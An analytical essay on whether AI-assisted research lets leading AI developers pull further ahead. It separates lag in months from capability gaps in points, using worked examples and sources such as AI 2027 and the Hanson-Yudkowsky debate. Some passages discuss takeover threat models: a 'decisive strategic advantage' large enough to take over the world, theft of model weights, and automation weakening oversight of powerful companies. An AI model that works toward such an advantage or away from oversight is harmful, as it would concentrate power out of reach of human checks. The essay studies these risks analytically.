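# Does AI-Assisted Development Widen the Gap Between Leading and Following AI Developers?

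## What it means for a lead to grow

AI-assisted development is the use of AI systems to build new ones. The companies that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, now use their own models to write code, run experiments and help pick research directions. The leader at any given time is the developer with the most capable models, and the others are followers. (Some writers compare countries instead, using "developer" to mean all the companies in a country.) If a better model helps its owner build the next one sooner, the leader might pull steadily away. Whether this happens is disputed, partly because "pulling away" can mean two different things.

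### How developers use AI to build AI

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into stages: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments (mostly writing code and collecting data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. AI R&D automation is the use of AI for any part of this work. It ranges from a chatbot that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage.

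Automation has gone furthest in coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into its products and research. OpenAI's researchers keep coding agents running all day, often several at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents' results are uneven, though. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that agents monitored training runs well and finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of the harder coding jobs in inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

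Choosing what to work on has changed least. Anthropic says its staff start by fixing bugs that someone else has specified, then work out how to reach goals they are given, and at the most senior level decide which problems deserve the effort. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. But AI is beginning to make such judgments too. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, and in some cases beat human experts.

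All this work produces a better model, which the developer can use to work on the next one, creating a loop. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) describes how the loop began, with improvements in the Claude chatbot leading to better coding agents and then to agents that work on their own. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that each version of Claude might soon build the next without human involvement. Better software can strengthen the loop by making automated researchers smarter or by letting the same hardware run more of them.

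Two things also slow this process. Experiments need computing power, which clever AI researchers don't supply, and organisations take time to fit new tools into their work. In July 2025, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, asked a workshop of experts whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off, and they could not agree. CSET doubts that new data will settle the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

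Suppose the loop is real and strong. That still settles very little about a race, because the follower has a loop of its own.

### Three meanings of "faster"

People who talk about AI speeding up research may have any of three quantities in mind, and the numbers come out very different.

- **Task speed-up** is how much faster a person finishes a given task with AI than without it.
- **Labour uplift** is the factor by which AI multiplies the useful output of a developer's research staff.
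- **Progress acceleration** is the factor by which a developer's models improve faster than they did in an earlier period.

Only progress acceleration bears directly on a lead. The other two get more attention because they are easier to ask people about.

Task speed-up will usually be larger than labour uplift. When AI makes a kind of work quicker, people do more of it, including work they would once have skipped. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive data dashboard. The dashboard would have taken far longer without AI, but it was never very important to the project. In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about speed and value separately. To measure value, it asked questions such as how many copies of them, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median worker reported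 being 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. These are self-reports, and in an earlier METR study people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. The difference between the two answers is probably more trustworthy than either answer.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's claims about one of its models, distinguishes two kinds of labour uplift. In "serial" uplift, everyone at the company does everything X times as fast. In "parallel" uplift, the company has X times as many people. Serial uplift is much more valuable, since extra people have to divide up the work and wait for one another. Both differ from the share of work that AI does. If models write 90% of a company's code, its staff are not necessarily ten times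 as productive.

Progress acceleration comes out smaller again, because staff time is only one of the things that progress depends on. Redwood Research's estimate runs as follows. Better algorithms take labour and experiment compute, the computing power that goes into research trials. With experiment compute held fixed, a labour uplift of X speeds up work on algorithms by roughly X^0.55, so an uplift of 4 gives about 2.15. But algorithms supply only about two thirds of AI progress. The other third comes from larger training runs, and faster researchers don't make those any larger. The total is therefore

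2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75.

Four times the labour gives well under twice the progress. The exponent is a guess, and Redwood Research also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The same calculation with those values gives about 1.3 and 2.1, which is a wide range to base an argument on.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction. She asks how large the labour uplift must be if software alone is to double the overall pace. Software would then have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, the uplift has to be the square of that, so 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and keeping up the doubled pace then takes still more labour, maybe tenfold in all. So one person can report "ten times" and another "twice" about the same company in the same month,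 and both can be right. (Twice is about what METR measured at Anthropic, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with a range that Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives as roughly 1.3 to 3.)

### What progress is measured in

To call progress faster, one needs a scale to measure it on. Two are in common use.

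Effective compute is the computing power a developer trains with, multiplied by its gains in algorithmic efficiency. A method that needs half the compute for the same result therefore doubles effective compute. In 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. Its later best guess, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is that the compute needed falls tenfold each year, but the 80% range runs from twofold to fiftyfold, so these estimates are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

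The concept also simplifies by treating an efficiency gain as the same at every scale of training, when some gains vary with scale. Epoch AI describes a comparison between the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold in a small training run and 26-fold in a run thirty times larger. If that pattern is common, a follower with less hardware benefits less from the same idea.

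The second scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model. Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, using a method from educational testing that allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

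A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. How much a few points raise a model's expected score depends on the benchmark. Going from 145 to 150 raises the expected score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, from 48% to 72%. WeirdML is about as difficult, but its scores rise more gradually with capability, so the same five points raise the expected score from 49% to 59%.

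*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using such a scale to detect the kind of sudden acceleration that AI R&D automation might cause. The index is less useful for measuring small differences between two models. GPT-5.5, for example, scores about 158, but Epoch AI's interval for it runs from 155 to 166.

### Months behind and points behind

There are two ways to measure how far a follower trails. The lag is the number of months between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. The capability gap is the difference between their scores on a test or index on the same date. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

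A lead can be measured in points or in months, but the conversion rate between them varies. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain the roughly eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The number of months a point represents depends on how fast the leader was improving when it passed through that part of the scale, and AI assistance, if it works, changes that speed.

The lag has one technical advantage. ECI points belong to a scale that Epoch AI chose. Stretch the upper half of the scale and the gap between two strong models grows, although nothing has happened to the models. The lag stays put, because it depends only on the dates when each developer passed the same mark. (Progress acceleration has the gap's weakness here. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, on that scale.)

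The right measure depends on the purpose. The gap matters to a customer choosing a model today, or to an army comparing its cyber tools with a rival's. A government that wants to repair its software before a second company's models can break into it needs to know the lag, because that is how much time it has.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two can differ. Suppose a developer's models improve by 12 points a year until they reach level 100, and by 24 points a year after that, because at 100 they become good enough to double the pace of research. The slower rate is close to OpenAI's between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The leader has just reached 100. The follower is at 96 and improving by one point a month, so it is four months behind.

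In case A, each developer uses only its own models. The leader immediately starts to gain two points a month. The follower continues to gain one point a month until it reaches 100 four months later, when the leader is at 108. From then on both improve at the same rate, so the gap stays at 8 points, twice what it was at the start. But the lag is still four months, because the follower reaches every level four months after the leader did.

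In case B both companies get the speed-up at the same time, perhaps because the leader sells access to its model and the follower's researchers use it too. Both gain two points a month from the first day, so a chart of their scores would still show a gap of 4 points. But the follower now needs only two months to cover those 4 points, so its lag falls from four months to two.

Reality may well lie between A and B, because CSET found that companies often use new models internally before releasing them. If the follower gets the leader's model two months late, the gap settles at 6 points and the lag at three months.

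In case C the follower gets half of the speed-up and improves by 18 points a year, both below and above level 100. After a year the leader is at 124 and the follower at 114, a gap of 10 points. The leader passed 114 in its seventh month, so the lag is now five months, and it keeps growing as long as the follower improves more slowly than the leader.

| | Leader after a year | Follower after a year | Capability gap | Lag |
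|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 96 | 4 points | 4 months |
| Case A: own models only | 124 | 116 | 8 points | 4 months |
| Case B: both speed up at once | 124 | 120 | 4 points | 2 months |
| Case C: follower gets half | 124 | 114 | 10 points | 5 months |

The year-end figures for case C don't show that the lag falls before it rises. At first the borrowed speed helps the follower, which covers the ground up to 100 faster than the leader did, and after a little under three months the lag has fallen below three months. Over the same period, the gap grows from 4 points to more than 5. The follower then reaches ground that the leader crossed at 24 points a year, and because the follower crosses it at 18, the lag starts to rise. By month eight the lag is back at four months and the gap has doubled. An observer in the third month could therefore use the lag to report that the follower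 was catching up, or the gap to report that it was falling behind.

### Why feedback alone does not lengthen the lag

Case A did not depend on the numbers. Let v(x) be the speed at which a developer improves when its best model is at level x, and suppose that v depends on nothing else. The time it takes to climb from level a to level b is then

∫ₐᵇ dx / v(x).

This integral has the same value for every developer, regardless of when the developer starts. The follower therefore takes exactly as long as the leader did to cover each stretch, and the lag never changes.

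In case A, the follower stays four months behind however strong the feedback is. If the pace doubles again at level 124, to 48 points a year, the follower reaches that level four months after the leader, and the gap settles at 16 points. Even if v rises so steeply that the leader's capability grows without limit within a year, the follower's does the same four months later. The capability gap in the meantime could be enormous, and what the leader might do with those four months is a serious worry. But the lag is still constant, so the premise that AI improves itself is not enough to show that the leader gets further and further ahead in time.

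Over any stretch of levels, the lag changes by the time the follower takes minus the time the leader took. Being behind does not by itself make the lag grow; the follower has to be slower than the leader was *at the same level*. It might be slower because it has fewer chips or less money than the leader had at that point, or because it lacks a method that the leader keeps secret.

Asymmetries can also favour the follower. It can read what the leader publishes, hire the leader's former employees, or train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation). It also reaches each level later, when chips are better and cheaper. Any of these lets it make the same progress faster than the leader did, and the lag then shrinks even while both companies accelerate.

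There are three main views on which asymmetries between leaders and followers matter most. The first is that AI assistance makes leads compound, because the leader has the best AI systems for research and can keep them to itself. The second is that followers keep pace because the leader's gains leak to them. The third is that computing power and money decide the gap, and AI assistance matters less than either. These views differ on how large the speed-up from AI assistance is, whether it leads to further speed-ups, how much of it reaches followers, and what the measured lags show.

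## The view that AI assistance makes leads compound

People who expect leads to compound point out that leading AI companies already give new models to their own researchers first. The researchers use each model to run more experiments, fix more bugs and produce more training material than the previous one allowed, so the next model is ready sooner. The company can keep that model to itself too, while its rivals work with their own weaker models or whatever the leader has chosen to sell. By the time the rivals have an equally good model, the leader has been using a better one for months.

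A model's makers may also get more out of it than a customer would. In *When AI Builds AI*, the CSET workshop report, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) point out that a company's researchers know their model's strengths and weaknesses, can choose its tasks accordingly, and can tailor it to their own kind of work. One participant from a leading company had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

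Holding a model back does not lengthen the lag on its own, though, since a follower with the same resources still progresses as fast as the leader did at the same stage. Secrecy only takes away the follower's shortcuts, but that could still matter a great deal. Suppose the leader has more chips, but the follower copies just enough to cancel that advantage, and the lag stays at six months for years. If the leader then stops the copying, its extra chips start to lengthen the lag. The compounding view therefore needs another asymmetry besides secrecy, and most of its holders find it in computing power.

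### Chips that do research

An automated researcher is a program, so a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario, worked out month by month from forecasts, in which an American company called OpenBrain automates its research ahead of a Chinese rival called DeepCent. In March 2027, OpenBrain uses about 6% of its computing power to run 200,000 copies of a model named Agent-3. Together they match 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at thirty times human speed. But OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because experiments still require chips and extra programming labour brings diminishing returns. Its overall progress roughly doubles.

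A rival with half as many copies could still be at a significant disadvantage, because chips are used to run experiments as well as AI researchers. On Redwood Research's exponent, doubling the labour while experiment compute stays the same speeds up work on algorithms by 2^0.55, or about 1.46 times. A company with twice the chips can also double its experiments, so its speedup should be larger.

Before automation, a company short of chips could make up some of the difference with talented people, as Kokotajlo and colleagues say DeepSeek did with its V3 model. Late in their scenario, AI does all the research on both sides, so the company with more chips also has more researchers, and talented people can no longer make up the difference. This is probably the best reason to think that automation will change the race. It requires only that the leader have more hardware to run its model, not that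 the model be better.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a shorter version of the argument in January 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He defended US limits on chip exports to China, which some people thought were not working because DeepSeek had just released two models that came close to American ones. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have the chips. If China could not get them, only the US and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. Because AI can eventually help make smarter AI, he argued, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

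Amodei called this a possibility and said it was unclear whether the one-sided world would last. The claim also depends heavily on chips, because the feedback is supposed to make a lead last, but the lead itself comes from hardware. If China does get millions of chips, he expects a "bipolar world" in which both countries have powerful AI, even though AI would be helping to build AI in both. DeepSeek's success was weak evidence against him because the large gap in chips he had in mind had not yet opened. The company reportedly had 50,000 advanced chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the main American developers had.

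Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, argues that more computing power lets a developer run more experiments, which turn up better algorithms, and that this cycle speeds up as models do more of the research. In this way "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", which in turn compounds into a durable lead. Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and thought it might be possible to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The US would first have to stop Chinese developers from smuggling in American chips, using them in data centres abroad, and using American models without permission.

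That last condition is a problem for the simple version of the argument that leads compound. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and also use those models as tools in their own AI research, so the leader's models help the follower's research too. In the paper's second scenario, the US fails to act, and Chinese models in 2028 are only a few months behind or nearly level. AI speeds up research in both scenarios. Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping its models away from competitors is a reason for caution about the 12 to 24 month figure, but the company has no obvious interest in exaggerating how easily its lead could disappear.

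### The lead in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the most detailed account of a race of this kind, but the lead in it does not develop as one would expect if leads compounded.

In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it in late 2025. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI, and faster than anyone else's. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain and is losing ground on algorithms because its models are weaker. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which can triple the pace of its algorithmic progress, and decides not to release it.

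Up to this point the leader is pulling away, much as the theory predicts. Then, in February, Chinese spies steal Agent-2. DeepCent uses the stolen model in its own research, and a spy still inside OpenBrain passes on algorithmic secrets. By August DeepCent is only two months behind. The story has two endings, one where OpenBrain races on and one where it slows down to make its AI safer. Each multiplier in the table is how many times faster a company's algorithms improve than they would without AI.

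| Date in the scenario | DeepCent's lag | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 1.5 | Not given |
| August 2027 | 2 months | 25 | 10 |
| November 2027, race ending | 3 months | Over 50 | Not given |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | None | 20 or more | Similar |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | Small and growing | 200 | 150 |

A multiplier of 25 against 10 doesn't necessarily mean that the lead is growing. OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 4 in March to 25 in August, passing through 10 on the way. A follower on the same path two months later could show the same pair of numbers without ever falling further behind. Hardware does point to a growing lag. In August OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent has 10%, and the US is tightening export controls and has just caught the last spy through wiretaps.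 Kokotajlo and colleagues then judge the gap "more likely to lengthen than shorten", and by November it is three months.

In the race ending, the lag is half what it was in mid-2026, even after well over a year of accelerating automation. The theft and the spy shortened it by four months, and self-improving AI has lengthened it by one. OpenBrain's American rivals, who steal nothing, release models in July 2027 that approach what OpenBrain had in January. They are then a little over six months behind, which is well within the range of their initial lag. The scenario is fiction, and its authors call much of it guesswork, so it is not evidence about real lags. But it shows that people who take self-improving AI very seriously can still expect the lag to be short.

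### What a few months are worth

They worry anyway, because of how much ground a short lag can cover. At a multiplier of 1.5, DeepCent's six months in 2026 correspond to nine months of algorithmic progress at the pace of researchers without AI. At a multiplier of 50, three months correspond to more than twelve years. The lag has halved and the distance has grown more than sixteenfold. (The distance shrinks again if progress runs into a ceiling. A leader that has stopped improving keeps its advantage only until the follower arrives.)

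Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a historical argument of this kind in August 2019. He was replying to people who thought that gradual progress, shared among many companies and countries, would keep any one of them from getting far ahead. He granted them a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and asked whether one actor could still gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a large enough lead, in technology and otherwise, to take over the world.

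Kokotajlo thought a lead of thirty years would have been enough during the industrial era. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once there were iron-hulled steamships. If history sped up by a factor of 10 to 100, the equivalent lead would be between three years and about four months, and technology companies quite often have leads of that length. He also expected the leader to keep its lead for a few years and probably extend it, since it could hoard its discoveries, attract investors and talented staff, and lobby for rules that hold competitors back.

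Kokotajlo later decided that this last step was wrong, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If every project hoards everything it finds, the lead in ideas grows but the lead in time does not, just as two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart as they speed up.

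If most discoveries are public, the leader does worse. In an invented example, a leader has 36 more ideas than its follower, which gains one a month and is therefore three years behind. Then the whole field speeds up tenfold. The leader now gains ten ideas a month, nine of them public and one secret, while the follower gains only the nine public ones. After a year the leader is 48 ideas ahead, but the follower is gaining nine a month, so its lag has shrunk from three years to just over five months.

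In his review, Kokotajlo accepts that a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster, but he does not expect the lead to last unless a large part of the research happens inside one organisation. He suggests that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably keep its lead. In his argument, the leader's advantage thus comes more from its share of all discoveries than from the quality of its models.

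The historical comparison is also incomplete, because the steamships had to be built before they could beat the older fleets. Twelve years' worth of better algorithms might be decisive in hacking, where the product is software, but a leader that wants robots or weapons has to wait for factories. Even the superhuman AI in *AI 2027* runs into this limit when it starts designing robots.

A leader could also make a temporary lead durable by using the few months when the capability gap is wide to gain other advantages over its rivals. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain spends its lead on safety work, and its Chinese rival DeepCent draws level. But by then the President has forced five trailing American companies to sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which gives it 50% of the world's total, five times DeepCent's share. American cyberattacks, and the precautions they force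 on DeepCent, slow the Chinese project by about 25% and later by 40%. OpenBrain then moves ahead again. This way of making a lead durable depends on governments at least as much as on AI.

### Why earlier leads did not last

An obvious objection is that no country managed to stay decades ahead of all the others in industrial technology, so there is little reason to expect an AI company to manage the equivalent. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial machinery from leaving the country, but entrepreneurs and spies carried the designs out.

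Kokotajlo replies in his review that Britain's competitors had an entire economy to steal from and decades to do it, whereas an AI company can keep its ideas inside one organisation and need only protect them for a few years or even months. Spying, poaching staff and copying a product all take human time, and there is no particular reason to expect them to speed up tenfold if research does. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its bomb four years after the Americans. Those four years were not enough for the United States to dominate the world, but in a field moving ten times as fast, a four-year lead would be worth forty years of progress at the old rate.

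Automation could also make secrets easier to keep, because fewer people would need to know them. Writers on the concentration of power mainly fear that this would weaken oversight. With fewer employees to object, resign or talk to a journalist, control of a very powerful company could end up with a handful of executives, or with whoever can put pressure on them. Toner and colleagues add that faster research may widen the gap between the systems inside leading companies and those the public can use, and with it the imbalance of power between those companies and everyone else. Rivals would also lose a source of information. In *AI 2027*, only about 200 OpenBrain employees know what Agent-2 can do, and when the company later pushes out people it doesn't trust, it loses little because AI does so much of the work.

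The reply is convincing about the slow ways of catching up but much less so about the fast ones. Once AI models do a company's research, a thief who copies their weights gets the same researchers, which is how DeepCent closes its four-month gap. A follower with an ordinary customer account can also use the leader's model for its own research from the day the model goes on sale.

The leader could refuse to sell its technology, but Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose picture of gradual progress Kokotajlo had adopted for the sake of argument, objected in 2019 that this would hold it back. A project has to trade for chips, energy and other people's innovations, he argued, so projects that sold their technology would grow much faster than one that kept everything in-house. According to Kokotajlo's review, Christiano did accept that a major world power might pull ahead of the others and eventually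 win a war easily. A government can fund secret research from taxes, whereas a company that keeps its best model to itself must find investors willing to pay for the chips in the meantime.

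## The view that followers keep pace

A company that sells access to its best model is selling research help to any paying customer, including its rivals. Parker Whitfill, who studies the economics of AI, thinks this undermines the idea that self-improving AI will lock in the leader's position. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which helps to train GPT-7, which helps to train GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train its own GPT-9. The follower would be ahead without having paid for any of the research behind GPT-7 and GPT-8.

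### Hiring the leader's model

The last step of Whitfill's argument goes too far. Customers can use GPT-8 for research, but they don't get the data, code and training methods that produced it. The follower would use GPT-8 to improve its own older methods, while OpenAI would use the same model to improve better ones. Equal help makes the two companies equally fast, which shortens the lag but leaves OpenAI ahead. The follower could at most draw level, and to do that it would have to start from GPT-8 itself, using weights that it had stolen or that OpenAI had published.

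How far the lag shrinks depends on how soon the follower gets the model. Take the earlier invented example, in which the follower is four months and 4 points behind and both companies gain a point a month. A new model now multiplies the pace of research by m. The leader has it at once, and the follower gets it d months later. In those d months the leader gains an extra (m − 1)d points. Once both are working at the new pace of m points a month, the lag is

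(4 + (m − 1)d) / m = d + (4 − d)/m.

If the leader releases the model immediately and it makes research ten times as fast, the lag falls from four months to 12 days and the gap stays at 4 points. If the leader waits two months, the lag falls to 2.2 months, but the gap grows to 22 points. The stronger the speed-up, the closer the lag comes to the release delay. A delay of more than four months has no further effect, because by then the follower has built an equally good model of its own. So Whitfill's argument supports a shorter lag at best, and gives no reason to expect a smaller gap in points.

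One objection is that leaders can keep their best models internal, as they already do temporarily. A chart from OpenAI shows its median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from about $150 in July 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that the jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, outsiders waited at most about six weeks, since the model was public by early September.

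Waiting longer to release a model would protect the lead better, but the leader would lose sales. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that developers can keep enlarging their training runs only if revenue grows fast enough to pay for them. A leader that withholds its model also needs its closest competitors to withhold theirs, since followers could otherwise use the second-best model.

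The leader could instead ration its model. Limits on use would hurt a follower if automated research takes a great deal of AI labour, as it does in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies at once. When chips are scarce, the leader loses little revenue by rationing, because it can use the computing capacity it doesn't sell. At other times, rationing means turning away the biggest customers.

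The leader could instead forbid customers from using its model to build competing ones. Whitfill asks how a company would enforce such a ban, legally or technically. Much of the work of training a model looks like ordinary programming or data analysis, so a filter strict enough to stop a rival's engineers would probably obstruct many other customers too. A company could avoid the problem by selling only narrow tools, or finished products that its AI has made, but it would then give up the market for general-purpose agents.

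The argument would be hard to defend if a developer had chips comparable to the leader's and prompt access to its newest models, but still fell more months behind. It would also look weaker if followers that lost access to those models kept up just as well.

### Copying is cheaper than discovering

A follower can benefit from the leader's research without access to the leader's model, often just by knowing what worked. Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1995) study the same effect among countries in *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*. In their economic model, the leading countries' discoveries drive long-run growth everywhere. Followers grow faster than leaders for a time because copying is cheaper than inventing, but copying tends to get more expensive as they catch up, and their growth slows.

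Applied to AI, this suggests that a follower two years behind can get to one year behind with fairly little effort, and that closing the last few months is the hard part. It also limits the lag. Suppose copying removes a tenth of the remaining gap every month. Then a follower that discovers nothing itself still ends up no more than ten months behind, however fast the leader moves. The gap in points has no such limit and grows with the leader's pace. If AI also speeds up copying, for instance by rebuilding a method from a short published description, the limit on the lag falls.

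Followers may not catch up completely. *Technological Diffusion, Conditional Convergence, and Economic Growth*, a study of national productivity, found strong evidence that technology spreads between countries, but also found lasting differences due to geography and institutions. Differences in chips and money might have a similar effect among AI developers. In a separate analysis of competing firms, Barro and Sala-i-Martin found that if industry leaders have lower research costs, they end up doing all the research. Better AI assistants could give leading AI developers that advantage, which would leave followers permanently copying them, perhaps only a few months behind but never ahead.

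Easy copying may also slow the leader down. Barro and Sala-i-Martin conclude that when property rights in ideas are weak, leaders have too little incentive to invent and followers have too much incentive to copy. Followers could therefore stay close behind the leader while everyone progresses more slowly.

The catch-up argument would be wrong if the lag kept growing after the leader's methods became common knowledge. Its claim about rising costs would be wrong if close followers gained on the leader as easily as distant ones.

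### Hanson's case against the runaway project

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether a single AI project could quickly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. They used "foom" to mean a very sudden rise in capability.

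Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for making better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They used their own tools to build better ones, decades before most people saw the point, but they never became radically productive. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thinks this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and a team working alone can't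 supply them. In *Is The City-ularity Near?* he makes the same argument about minds, comparing them to cities, which work well because people have got many details right, so no city suddenly becomes vastly better than all the others.

If AI progress consists of many small improvements by many developers who trade with and copy each other, the whole industry may grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. Hanson listed conditions that widen the winner's margin, such as unequal resources or designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Leaks, shared standards and firms' need for each other's products narrow that margin.

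Yudkowsky replied that it would be hard to transfer learned knowledge between AI systems. Two programs with different designs store their knowledge in different forms, so each would have to do its own learning, and the gains from self-improvement would stay with the system that produced them. Hanson answered that new technologies nearly always start with many different designs and then settle on a standard one, after which people can share improvements.

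Hanson was right about this. Today's leading language models are mostly variants of the Transformer, and they all work in ordinary text, so one model's answers can be used directly to train another. He did much worse at predicting how AI would be built. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture, and had hopes for projects like Cyc, a huge database of logically connected facts. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which reviews the debate's predictions, counts Yudkowsky's doubts about Cyc among the easy calls. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his later view that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks badly wrong.

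These mistakes matter for the argument because they concern how large a single advance can be. A general model is very expensive to train but takes little work to adapt to each new job, which makes it a larger single advance than Hanson expected. But several companies produced such models within a short time of each other, so none of them gained a runaway lead. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson says that very large advances, advances that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that stay secret for long inside one project are each rare, and that the combination is rarer still. The first two now look less rare than he thought, so his case depends much more on the claim that secrets don't last.

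In the debate, Yudkowsky distinguished three cases. If progress is smooth enough, no project wins outright, even when everybody keeps secrets. If it is somewhat steeper, a project can pull ahead by compounding its gains, but only if developers don't share. If progress has cliffs, a single discovery can put one project out of reach even after years of free exchange. Yudkowsky thought AI had cliffs, but the second case is enough for a lead to grow by a few months a year if the leader stops sharing.

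China's AI industry offers some support for Hanson's view. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of companies there with competitive models. One is Meituan, a food-delivery company, which released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, it was among the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. With so many developers, China can stay competitive even if one or two fail. Popularity is a poor measure of capability, though, since customers also choose models for their price. Gul also describes the contest at the very top as mainly between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

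Hanson's argument puts only loose limits on the lag and the gap. He was disputing a story in which one AI goes from unnoticed to ruling the world within weeks, so his view allows for a leader's advantage growing from four months to a year. He would be wrong if a developer stopped trading with the others, relied on its own discoveries and still advanced faster than all of them combined.

### Diminishing returns to scale

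So far followers have kept pace because something reaches them from the leader or from the rest of the field. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even a developer with a small, fixed budget will end up with models about as good as the leader's, because extra computing power buys less and less. They measure a model by its loss, which is its average error in predicting the next piece of a text. For a model trained with C units of computing power, the loss is

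L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

The 1.7 is error that no amount of computing power removes. Each year better hardware multiplies what a dollar buys by 1.4, and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8. Both developers get these gains. The leader also spends about 3.57 times as much each year as the year before, while the follower always spends $1,000. If they start out equal with computing power C₀, then after t years the gap in loss is

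1070 × [(1.4 × 2.8)^t C₀]^(−0.155) − 1070 × [(1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57)^t C₀]^(−0.155).

The gap first rises to a peak, then shrinks towards zero because both terms do. The same equations give the lag, which behaves very differently.

| Years since both spent $1,000 | Cost of the leader's training run | Gap in loss | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 (peak of the gap) | $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
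| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

The follower takes almost two years to cover what the leader covers in one, so its lag grows by nearly six months every year indefinitely. The lag stops mattering on this measure only because the leader has no loss left to remove. In a follow-up paper from the same MIT group, Fogelson and colleagues use slightly different growth rates. Their follower moves along the leader's path at 0.55 times the leader's speed, so its lag also grows.

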